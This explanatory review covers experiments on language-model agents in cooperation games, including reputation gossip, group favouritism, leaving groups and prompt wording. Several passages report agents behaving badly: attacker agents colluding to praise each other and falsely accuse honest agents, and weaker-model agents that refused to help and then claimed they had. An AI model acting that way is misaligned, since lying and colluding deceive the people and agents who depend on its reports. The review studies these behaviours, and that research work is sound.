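
In Zhu and colleagues' game, the recipient writes the report, so a free rider that a donor has rightly refused can present the refusal as selfish. A selfish recipient also has no direct reason to tell the truth, since it will never meet the donor again.

Zhu and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In the first, a single agent never helped anyone and posted no messages. The other agents helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In the second, two agents never helped anyone. They praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two attackers.

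According to Zhu and colleagues, the more capable agents checked public reports against their own experience. In the basic game, this can show an agent who lies, though not much about its next partner, whom it has never met. If an agent helps someone and then reads a complaint from that recipient, it knows not to trust the recipient's other reports. Detecting liars becomes harder as their number grows, and two attackers are a mild test because one owner could run hundreds of agents that vouch for each other.

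When donors could also report on themselves, agents running strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Agents running some weaker models refused to help and then claimed they had, which lowered their own earnings in the long run.

Gossip can mislead even when no one lies. Ren and colleagues found that about 90 percent of gossip in the energy programme was positive, so an agent that relied on it would hear little about free riders. This did no visible harm in a population of 20, where agents could learn from their own meetings and removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points. In a large population, an agent would depend much more on what others said.

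### Favouring one's own group

Partner choice can sort agents by something other than their contributions. Chen divided eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them distribute points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points among a member of its own group, a member of the other group and itself. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it is much more up to date than the network experiments.

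The group's name alone typically raised the advantage agents gave their own group by about two points. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, seeing how the groups had behaved added roughly another 3.5 to 8 points. Agents also favoured strangers with the same label. Two 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, divided points almost equally after real play.

Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When everyone in the history had shared equally, favouritism nearly disappeared. When an agent's own group had favoured the other group, agents on every model also favoured the other group. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no fixed loyalty to it. GPT-6 Astra fits this account. When the history showed both groups favouring their own, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so by only 0.8.

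Favouritism undermines partner choice if it makes agents prefer a free rider from their own group to a contributor from another. Chen tested this with a stingy member of the agent's own group and a generous outsider. When group labels were hidden, agents on the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, and those on the four smallest gave more to the insider. When the labels were visible, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring the insider. Individual records can therefore correct the bias in capable models, at least when the labels are hidden. A stranger has no record, so the label has more influence, and a free rider might gain by joining a group with a good reputation.

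### When recent models leave

Chen's agents could also spend three of their ten points to change groups. When there were three groups and no mistreatment, agents on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models never did. After five rounds in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the rest went along with it, 92 to 100 percent of agents on 14 of the 15 models spent the points to leave.

They also seldom left their group for a richer one. In another experiment, agents were offered a free move to a richer group and could keep their own wealth. Agents on eight models never accepted, and agents on six others accepted at most 10 percent of the time. Those who declined usually did so because their own group had treated them well. People in the experiment with free entry, by contrast, kept moving into groups that were doing well. When the richest other group invited them, 93 percent of GPT-4o agents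 and all GPT-4o mini agents moved, but at most 3 percent of agents on several stronger models did, including GPT-5.4 and o3.

Agents that left a group lost more than the three points deducted for leaving. With 11 of the 15 models, members gave about nine points to an established member and one to a newcomer. This discourages serial defectors, but a contributor that leaves a bad group loses just as much.

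These are single decisions after scripted events, and the agents never faced the consequences. The mistreatment was also blatant, and a free rider that quietly skips half its work might provoke no reaction. The results show that recent models will leave a bad group, but not that agents contribute more when leaving is possible.

### Wording and descriptions

Instructions can change the results as much as the rules do. Fardnia and colleagues found that agents cooperated 65 percent of the time with neutral instructions, 89 percent when told to maximise their own wealth and 93 percent when told to maximise society's. The selfish goal raised cooperation here, but it sharply lowered most models' contributions in the experiment by Huynh and colleagues. The agents may have inferred that cooperating would keep their partners, but such small models may only have reacted to the wording. Even the neutral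 instructions told agents to base later choices on what their neighbours had done, so they were partly following instructions when they responded to defectors.

In Chen's study, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to nothing. The nine stronger models showed a clear effect under all four wordings of the prompt.

How a candidate describes itself may also affect whether agents choose it. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) tested how agents choose partners when candidates differ in personality but not in capability. Agents without a personality of their own mostly chose conscientious partners, while conscientious agents preferred vigilant and open ones. The study had no contribution game, so these preferences may be unrelated to which agents contribute, and a free rider can easily describe itself as conscientious.

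In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue that claims about emergent behaviour in groups of language models need tests that remove one mechanism at a time. Their setup is close to the one needed to test partner choice. Agents see each group member's contribution, rate it and are told that the ratings will influence whom they play with later. The missing test would keep the ratings but assign partners at random, tell the agents so, and compare their contributions with those in the original setup.

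### Agents that could not contribute

Agents may also drop a partner that was willing to contribute but unable to. In Fardnia and colleagues' game, an agent must defect if it cannot afford to pay all its neighbours. A cooperator with seven neighbours pays $0.35 a round. If none of them cooperates, it has $0.30 left after two rounds and must defect in the third. Its neighbours see only the defection, so they may cut their links to it even though it lost most of its money helping them.

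Some models can tell misfortune from misconduct when they know the cause. Chen let agents spend one point to disown a member of their group. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 96 to 100 percent of agents disowned a member who had cheated. Agents on several of the stronger models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-6 Astra, did not disown a member who had lost everything without cheating.

Showing each agent's balance would solve the problem in the network game, because neighbours could see who was unable to pay. It is harder to tell whether an agent was unable to do computing work. If one of the four companies' agents checks no entries because its machine has failed, the other owners must rely on that company's account, and a free rider could falsely claim the same failure.
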